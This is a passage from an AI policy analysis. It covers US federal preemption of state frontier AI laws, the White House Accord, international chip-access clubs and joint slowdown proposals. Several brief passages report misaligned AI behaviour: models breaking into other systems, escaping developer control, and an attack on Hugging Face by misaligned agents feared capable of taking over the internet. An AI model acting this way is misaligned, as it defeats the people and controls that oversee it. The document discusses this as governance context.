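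Bullock is more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the dangers harder to deny. The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, since states could legislate again afterwards. But three years is a long time in frontier AI, and Congress could extend the ban. Bullock would accept a one-for-one trade in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents replace state rules on the same subjects.

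### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier provisions out of the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with preemption close to what Bullock had asked for. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. States would keep their laws on child protection, on how people and businesses use AI, and on their own governments' purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the Act.

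Two details of the preemption could cause trouble. The summary names laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt them. The summary also mentions no end date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have lapsed after three years. Permanent preemption would be a much bigger concession than a three-year one, even on a narrow subject.

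The bill covers a different set of companies too. It sorts developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
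| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing outside assessment of whether precautions are adequate |

Suppose one company has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years. California requires it to publish a safety framework because its revenue is above $500 million, but the federal bill would not. A second company has revenue of $100 million and has spent $2 billion. It is exempt from California's full duties, but the federal bill would require both a framework and an audit. Spending is probably a better guide to danger than revenue, because a young company with rich investors can build a powerful model long before it has many customers. Even so, if the federal bill preempted California's law, the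 first company would no longer have to publish a framework.

Congress would also need to time the preemption carefully. The government would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and licensing auditors, and a new regulator could easily be late, as Europe's standards bodies were. If state laws lapsed on the day the president signed the Act, there could be a long period with neither state nor federal duties in force. A simple fix would be to start each part of the preemption only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

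The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it has not become law. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Trahan is preparing for this and published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service.

### Is California's law enough for the whole country?

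Copying S.B. 53 into federal law and preempting the states would be the easiest version of the exchange to agree on, because frontier companies already obey S.B. 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues that this federal law would be far too weak. S.B. 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and sets no minimum standard for a developer's precautions. A developer could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If it later found one of its models was dangerous, S.B. 53 would not require it to reduce the danger.

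The evidence so far supports the concern about standards. Bullock reports that xAI complies with S.B. 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in little detail, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that AI threatens human existence. California can penalise xAI for breaking its promises but has no practical way to make it promise more.

A weak law also does more damage at the federal level because it is harder to replace. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise its rules when the technology changes. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree that it should. A federal version of S.B. 53 that preempted state laws would make what California's governor called "a little, not enough" the most that any state could require.

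The FRONTIER Act deals with most of these problems. It requires audits, lets the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and allows the commerce secretary to restrict or suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order based on a preliminary finding could last 45 days, and one based on a full finding could last 90 days and be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The provision would also help industry, because it would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds, and companies could challenge an order in court. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June 2026, when the government used export controls to stop foreigners from using its Fable model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public.

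The bill still has gaps. Regulators could raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models, and the states might be unable to act in the meantime. The outside assessors would also judge only whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers expect enormous benefits from nearly every frontier model, so this test could allow a great deal of risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for changes to the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

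### Who bears the cost of a patchwork?

State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Supporters of preemption say that start-ups can't keep up with so many laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters praising the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

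The cost of complying with different state rules is a reasonable worry about many AI laws but a poor argument for preempting frontier rules. A start-up with 20 employees that sells recruitment software in ten states might pay a lawyer $15,000 to deal with each state's rules. One national rule could cut that bill from $150,000 to perhaps $30,000. But the FRONTIER Act wouldn't save the start-up anything, because it would leave in place state rules on how businesses use AI, including those on recruitment. The state frontier laws apply only to developers with enormous training budgets, for which complying with three very similar laws is a minor expense.

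Preemption broad enough to help small businesses would have to cover hiring, chatbots, deepfakes and much else. Congress would then need a federal rule on each of those subjects, because preemption without such rules would repeat the moratorium. Bullock favours preempting state laws one subject at a time, which is slower but makes it possible to see what the public gets for each state law it loses.

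The case for letting states experiment with frontier AI rules is stronger than the similarity of their laws suggests. California began with transparency, New York added faster incident reports, and Illinois added audits. Obernolte and Trahan then took parts of their draft almost word for word from California. Colorado's attempt to regulate algorithmic bias was less successful, and the state replaced it with a law that requires less of businesses. If Congress had made the same mistake, it would have applied to the whole country and been much harder to undo.

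But states are not well equipped to run the most ambitious of these experiments. Illinois's law gives officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, and developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock predicts a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licences. It could also hire specialists and use secret intelligence about weapons, which Illinois can't. But these advantages depend on the agency doing its job, and Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally sounded sceptical about AI safety. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, which is a useful safeguard in case an administration prefers not to enforce it.

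Relying on a few states also raises a democratic objection. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard for customers everywhere, much as some did with the EU's data protection law. Voters in Texas would then live under rules made in California and New York. A federal law would give them a say, but it could also leave Californians with less protection than they voted for.

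### The White House Accord

Trump found a way to respond to safety failures without a new law. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed for its xAI business. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

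Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

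The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
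| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company could meet all of these deadlines without making a model any safer. It has to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies set their own minimum standards, and the board meeting is only an aim. None of the four layers requires companies to publish the auditor's findings.

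*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The administration controls government contracts and export licences, so it could still punish a company that embarrasses it, but it could also use those powers against a company it simply dislikes. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if a company falsely told the public that it had complied, since the agency can pursue deceptive business practices.

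California's S.B. 53, which the administration wants to preempt, may offer the best chance of enforcing the accord. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's controls into its framework and then ignored them, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Without S.B. 53 or a federal equivalent, a company's promise to follow the accord would have much less legal force.

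The accord is therefore a poor substitute for the exchange Congress has been discussing. It gives safety advocates no enforceable standard and companies no relief from state laws. Its main value may be in preparing companies for legislation. Those that have already hired auditors and set up board committees would find it cheaper to comply with a law requiring them, and the text states that the measures might eventually become law. The people involved disagree about whether that should happen. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

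### Bargaining in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Trahan plans one bill requiring independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and another clarifying when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has prioritised protecting households from data centres' energy costs. The new majority can also call AI executives to testify under oath, which could produce evidence for stricter rules even if no bill passes.

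Passing a law will be much harder. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the veto threat as an opportunity to pass "sensible, light-touch regulation" (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Smith (2026), in the Lawfare analysis *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

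The election has mostly changed what each side can demand. When Republicans held both houses, they failed to pass preemption that offered almost nothing in return, and from January they can't pass any preemption without Democratic votes. Democrats can't get a federal standard without Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Any law that satisfies both parties will probably have to combine preemption with a federal standard, as the FRONTIER Act does.

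If the talks fail, state laws stay in force. That outcome is worse for companies than for safety advocates, so Democrats can reasonably ask for more than the July version of the FRONTIER Act offered, such as a power to lower the thresholds or preemption that expires. Their bargaining position will also improve if states keep passing stricter laws. But waiting too long is risky for safety advocates, because only the federal government has the expertise to deal with some of the gravest dangers, and without a law it will probably improvise, as it did with Fable.

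Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome President Trump's opposition. Mills also suggested that Democrats could put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year. Trump might then have to choose between accepting a testing requirement and vetoing the military's budget. Republican leaders tried the same tactic with the defence bill in 2025 and failed because members of their own party objected. Democrats would face a similar problem in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, unless they offered Republicans something in return, most obviously preemption.

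## Can access to markets and chips be traded for safety?

No legislature can impose a safety rule on all countries the way Congress can impose one on fifty states, so a country that dislikes a rule will usually want something in return for adopting it. Several proposals would offer access to foreign customers, to the advanced chips that AI developers need, or to AI models, and would deny that access to countries that refuse. The Montreal Protocol's members used a similar threat when they restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

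### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than models or companies. It would judge in four steps whether each country's regulator was doing its job.

1. **Standard.** Members agree on minimum rules that each country must write into its own law.
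2. **Audit.** The organisation checks whether a country has passed those rules and can enforce them.
3. **Certification.** A country that passes can trade freely in AI with other members.
4. **Sanction.** Members refuse AI products from countries without a certificate, and can also stop selling them chips and models.

In one version of the standard, a country would require a licence to train or release any model that uses more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require licences for companies that train large models and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers.

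Trager and colleagues want audits to assess the results of a country's regulation as well as its laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. An audit of the laws alone would pass a country whose regulator had too few staff to enforce them. Their proposal also draws on international regulation of aviation and shipping.

| Field | International body | What it checks | What other countries can do if a country falls short |
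|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO | Whether the country oversees its airlines and airports properly | Ban its airlines, as US regulators can |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Whether the country applies international shipping standards | Detain its ships or refuse them entry to port |
| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force | Whether the country has the right laws and achieves 11 results | Treat payments to and from it with more suspicion |

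In all three fields, national governments impose the penalties. This makes such a body easier to create, because no country has to give it the power to punish.

Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with the money-laundering recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. This increase is good evidence that countries adopt rules under this kind of pressure, but it doesn't establish that criminals launder less money, which is very hard to measure. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft account for much of that drop.

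Clubs often fail to carry out their threats because each member would rather leave punishment to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then lose its own certificate. Members would punish by default and would have to agree to stop. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

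The design also protects trade secrets fairly well, because developers would deal with their home regulators and international inspectors would deal mainly with those regulators. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

The import ban is the weakest part, because it would cover any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. A German carmaker might buy a component from a supplier whose engineer used an uncertified model to write some code, and nothing about the component would reveal this. A ban on only the uncertified models and the services that sell access to them would be much easier to enforce.

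The threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would also need to rise. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposed treaties use thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, generally lower than those in national laws. A low threshold is more cautious, but it makes more countries pay to comply, which gives more of them a reason to stay out.

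### Chips as the main lever

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) relies more heavily on hardware. The title alludes to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered countries help with nuclear power while trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, proposes that members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of the rules, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

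The United States and its democratic allies could trade access for safety because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. According to O'Keefe, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML can make the machines that print them. Members of the agreement could expel a country that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier hardware and software. They would detect violations through international inspections, reviews of each other's regulators and, less officially, the intelligence services of the most powerful members.

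Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions, two of them named after the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty:

- **Domestic regulation.** A government lets a company assemble huge numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight, which could include a risk assessment before training and independent tests before release.
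- **An International AI Agency.** The agency monitors whether national rules meet a common standard, and promotes research and access to AI.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members don't export advanced chips to a country whose rules the agency has not certified.
- **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at highly secure sites.

Under the first three, a company needs its government's approval to build up a large stock of chips, and a country needs the agency's approval to import them. Members would have to know where the chips are, so Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique identity, keeping a register and carrying out random audits. An auditor could also send a chip a mathematical challenge with a short deadline, without learning anything about the work the chip was doing. A missed deadline might mean the chip was busy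 with a secret training run.

The fourth institution, a merged American and allied project, would be the hardest to win support for. Having fewer competing developers should reduce the pressure to cut precautions, but China could easily see the project as a bid for dominance and speed up its own AI development. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase, and China might already have sped up by then.

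Chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods on the main nuclear export list, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe acknowledges. A country that lost access to AI chips would have fewer for its hospitals and universities as well as for its AI developers. Both plans would also be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

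### What could middle powers get in return?

Most countries have no frontier developer, and a safety rule offers them little they can sell. O'Keefe lists several things that members could give them:

- cheaper access to frontier models
- help with adapting models to local needs
- computing capacity reserved for running models
- training for local experts and officials
- cash

Members could undermine the agreement by offering benefits they can't withdraw. If they put chips in a country's data centre or gave it a copy of a model's weights, the country could break the rules the next day and keep the chips or weights. Members could end a subsidised subscription immediately. The recipient would prefer a benefit that members can't withdraw, because one they can switch off makes the country dependent on them. Fear of that dependence became much more reasonable after the US government cut foreigners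 off from Anthropic's strongest models.

Members might satisfy both sides by providing training and cash in yearly instalments, which a country keeps once received, and offering model access under a contract that specifies when they may withdraw it. O'Keefe would let recipients take the lead in saying what they want. Some governments in poorer countries think the nuclear agency's similar programmes delivered less than promised, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

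The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended a different exchange. The United States would offer partners useful AI applications so that they would need less frontier computing power of their own and would prefer America to other suppliers. Middle powers would get some of the same benefits, but in return for choosing American technology rather than for adopting safety rules.

### When does it pay to join?

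Suppose it would cost Country X 30 a year to comply with a club's rules, after subtracting the harm those rules would prevent at home. Its companies earn 60 a year from selling AI products abroad, and imported advanced chips are worth 50 a year to its economy. If X stays out, it loses its sales to members and any chips that only members can supply. It should join if

60m + 50c > 30,

where m is the share of its foreign sales that goes to members and c is the share of the chips' value that it would lose.

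| Members of the club | m | c | X's loss from staying out | X's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few small countries | 10% | 0% | 6 | Stay out |
| Those and several large markets | 40% | 0% | 24 | Stay out |
| All of those and the main chip exporters | 70% | 100% | 92 | Join |

X's compliance cost is the same in every row, but its loss from staying out rises slowly as markets join and then jumps when the chip exporters join. If X could replace 80% of the chips' value by buying from China, its loss in the last row would fall from 92 to 52, and it would still join.

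Country Y has the same costs and needs the same chips, but earns only 10 a year from AI sales abroad. Outside the largest club it would lose 57, so it should join too. But if Chinese chips replaced 80% of the chip supply it lost, its loss would fall to 17 and it should stay out. Members could still persuade it to join by offering model access worth 15 a year, which would raise its loss from staying out to 32. Benefit-sharing therefore matters most for countries that sell little AI abroad and have another source of chips.

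The example also shows why starting with only a few members is a problem. The first members must follow the rules before the club has much to offer them, so the main chip exporters need to be among the founders. The United States, whose companies design most of the chips, has no federal frontier law and would fail any audit that required one. A club without it would have to ban American models from its members' markets. Britain already resists compulsory testing for fear of losing those models, so few governments would believe a threat to ban them.

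### What do existing agreements require?

The United States already controls who can buy advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that sorted every country into one of three groups. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, and most of the world faced some. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips. The rule also covered where companies could store the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced its repeal that May, days before companies had to comply.

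The rule treated countries mainly according to their relations with Washington. A close ally with no AI law could import chips freely, while a neutral country with strict testing could not. An earlier Carnegie Endowment article (2024) called the attempt to keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of allies a "strategy of control". CNAS's advice on the Gulf had a similar aim. It supported building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook America in computing power.

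The largest supply-chain pact is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. By its June 2026 summit it had 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls "trustworthy systems" essential to its members' security and prosperity, which could mean well-tested AI or simply AI from friendly suppliers. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, was clearer about the purpose in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, where he described an AI race with China that America must win in innovation, market share and secure supply chains.

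On 15 November 2026, some members signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Financial Times counted nine governments, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), but Singapore also signed, making ten. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other nine as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

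According to a South Korean report by 박 (2026), *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, the signatories promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a large military or intelligence advantage. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five planned working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. None is dedicated to testing models or reporting incidents, though the last could cover both. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

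Protecting technology from theft contributes to safety because a criminal who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Belfield's plan for domestic regulation includes protection against such theft. But a developer that prevents theft can still lose control of the model, or sell it to someone who uses it to attack a hospital. Judging by the published accounts, a country can join Pax Silica and sign the declaration without requiring its developers to address either danger.

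Pax Silica still has much of what a safety club would need. Its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together dominate the chip supply chain. The State Department has also proposed spending up to $50 million on a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would check shipments cryptographically and use AI to identify risky ones. If it worked, members might be able to adapt it to track chips in the way Belfield proposes. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November whether anyone had won the contract, or how much Congress had provided of a planned $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains.

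The initiative does not make access conditional on safety. Members could agree, for example, that the largest chip orders go only to countries that require outside testing of frontier models. The United States would first have to accept that condition for itself, and Helberg's account of the race gives it little reason to. Bean notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Such a group would find it hard to agree on a common test.

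### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally promise not to discriminate between each other's products, and a club that bans AI from uncertified countries would be discriminating. Trager and colleagues reply that the rules have exceptions for measures that protect life and health, and for essential security interests. A ban that relied on the life and health exception might have to pass a necessity test, in which a WTO panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

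Preventing catastrophes is an important goal, and an international standard would make a club's ban look less like disguised protectionism. The hardest part is showing that no less restrictive measure would work. Suppose a careful developer in an uncertified country makes a translation model that would pass every test. A club that bans the model because the developer's government has no licensing law is restricting a safe product when it could have tested the model instead.

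The best defence is that a product test can't detect dangers that never reach the importing country's market. The same developer might be training a far more dangerous model at home, which could be stolen or escape its control. Only a competent regulator in the developer's own country could deal with that. This is a good argument for restricting chip exports, since the developer would need chips for its next model, but a weaker one for banning the translation model.

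A legal victory might not be worth much, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A large country that lost market access would probably retaliate directly, for example by withholding minerals that chipmakers need.

### Chinese chips and open-weight models

China is trying to build a chip industry independent of American and allied suppliers, and O'Keefe treats its success as one of the main uncertainties for his plan. Huawei already makes AI chips, though far fewer than the American company Nvidia. China's own developers want most of them, so China probably can't yet supply many other countries. But each new restriction on Western chips gives buyers another reason to want Chinese ones, so members would do best to threaten a cut-off rarely, and while they still dominate the market.

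Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more immediate alternative. The best are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American models. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a country outside the club could still use good AI. An import ban would also be almost impossible to enforce against a free file on the internet.

Open-weight models weaken the club's leverage over countries that only use AI, but those countries have little to regulate. If no company in a country trains large models, its compliance costs should be low, especially if the international organisation does the monitoring. The club has more leverage over a country that wants to build frontier models, because open weights don't replace the enormous number of chips it needs for training. Open-weight models are a bigger problem when their developer is in a country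 that refuses to join, because people everywhere can then use them, however weak their safeguards are.

China is the hardest case for all these plans. The United States already restricts its access to advanced chips for strategic reasons, so threatening to cut off supplies would have much less effect. For China to benefit from adopting safety rules, it would have to gain chips in return, which would reduce the United States' lead. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying sensitive technology but probably not sufficient, because other considerations would still apply. If China could pass every audit and still be denied the chips, it would have little reason to agree to audits. This conflict between preserving a lead and rewarding safety also arises when American and Chinese leaders discuss chip controls.

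### Resentment at exclusion

Countries outside a club may see its safety rules as an excuse to hold them back. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making this charge, but the charge is hard to answer when membership depends on an invitation. Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica left out Canada and Mexico, neither of which is hostile to the United States.

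Being included can also cause resentment in a partner country. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes protests by tens of thousands of people in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Governments that design benefit-sharing schemes tend to count a data centre as a benefit to the host country, but people living nearby may mainly see the loss of land, water and electricity.

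A published standard that any country can meet would answer part of the objection. Trager and colleagues also suggest reserving some seats on the organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology, while guaranteeing other countries a voice. They accept that a club of like-minded countries would be quicker to set up and that its members would be more willing to share secrets, but they expect outsiders to respect its standards less. As a compromise, they propose a modest standard for everyone and stricter rules among allies.

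O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit only democracies. The United States has already accepted the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as partners in protecting sensitive AI technology, so it would struggle to defend such a condition. A club open to any country with good enough safety rules would have to admit China if China met the standard, and the other members would then have to decide whether to sell it the chips.

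## Could rival powers agree to slow down together?

In a joint slowdown, each country would hold back its own developers on condition that the other did the same. Neither should lose ground if both kept their word, and the United States would not have to sell China any chips.

Suppose American developers are 12 months away from building a dangerously capable model and Chinese developers are 18 months away, while safety researchers need 24 months to learn how to control one. Halving a country's speed doubles the time its developers need.

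| | US builds the model | China builds the model | Safety work is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| Only the US slows down | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| Both slow down | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 24 |

If only the United States slows down, China still builds a model that nobody can control, but if both countries slow down, the United States stays ahead and the safety work is ready in time.

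The example assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. *America First*, a newsletter article, asks whether the United States could set the pace of AI development alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

An agreement that preserves each country's relative position appeals most to whichever country is ahead. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, which spared all three an expensive building race. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

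### Preparing the option

The mildest proposal is to develop the means to slow down without yet doing so. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

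Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to early counts, only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, though many of the most senior researchers had.

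The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The attack had shaken even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

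Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz replies that the vagueness was necessary because it allowed people to sign if they agreed that the tools are needed but disagreed about when to use them. That is a fair defence of the letter, but the signatories will still disagree when someone proposes using the tools.

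### Amodei's two plans

In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026). By September he had changed his mind, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

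The September essay proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step immediately and alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that these evaluators can publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The second step needs government help, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Nolan's example of the third step is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which would be in every government's interest.

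*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for American law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An expert agency could lengthen the wait.

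The wait would probably gain less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the rule would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task) by about four months. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

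According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has promised an experimental 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. This criticism is harsh for a first experiment by one company, which would lose customers to rivals if it waited much longer alone, but it is a reasonable warning against treating 14 days as a model for the law.

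### Treaties that wait for a danger sign

A conditional treaty restricts development only when an agreed danger sign appears. Until then it requires little beyond testing, so a government that doubts the danger could sign without giving up much.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member countries would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

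The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a softer version. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If companies passed that level, governments would encourage them to move staff and computing power to other work, such as new applications.

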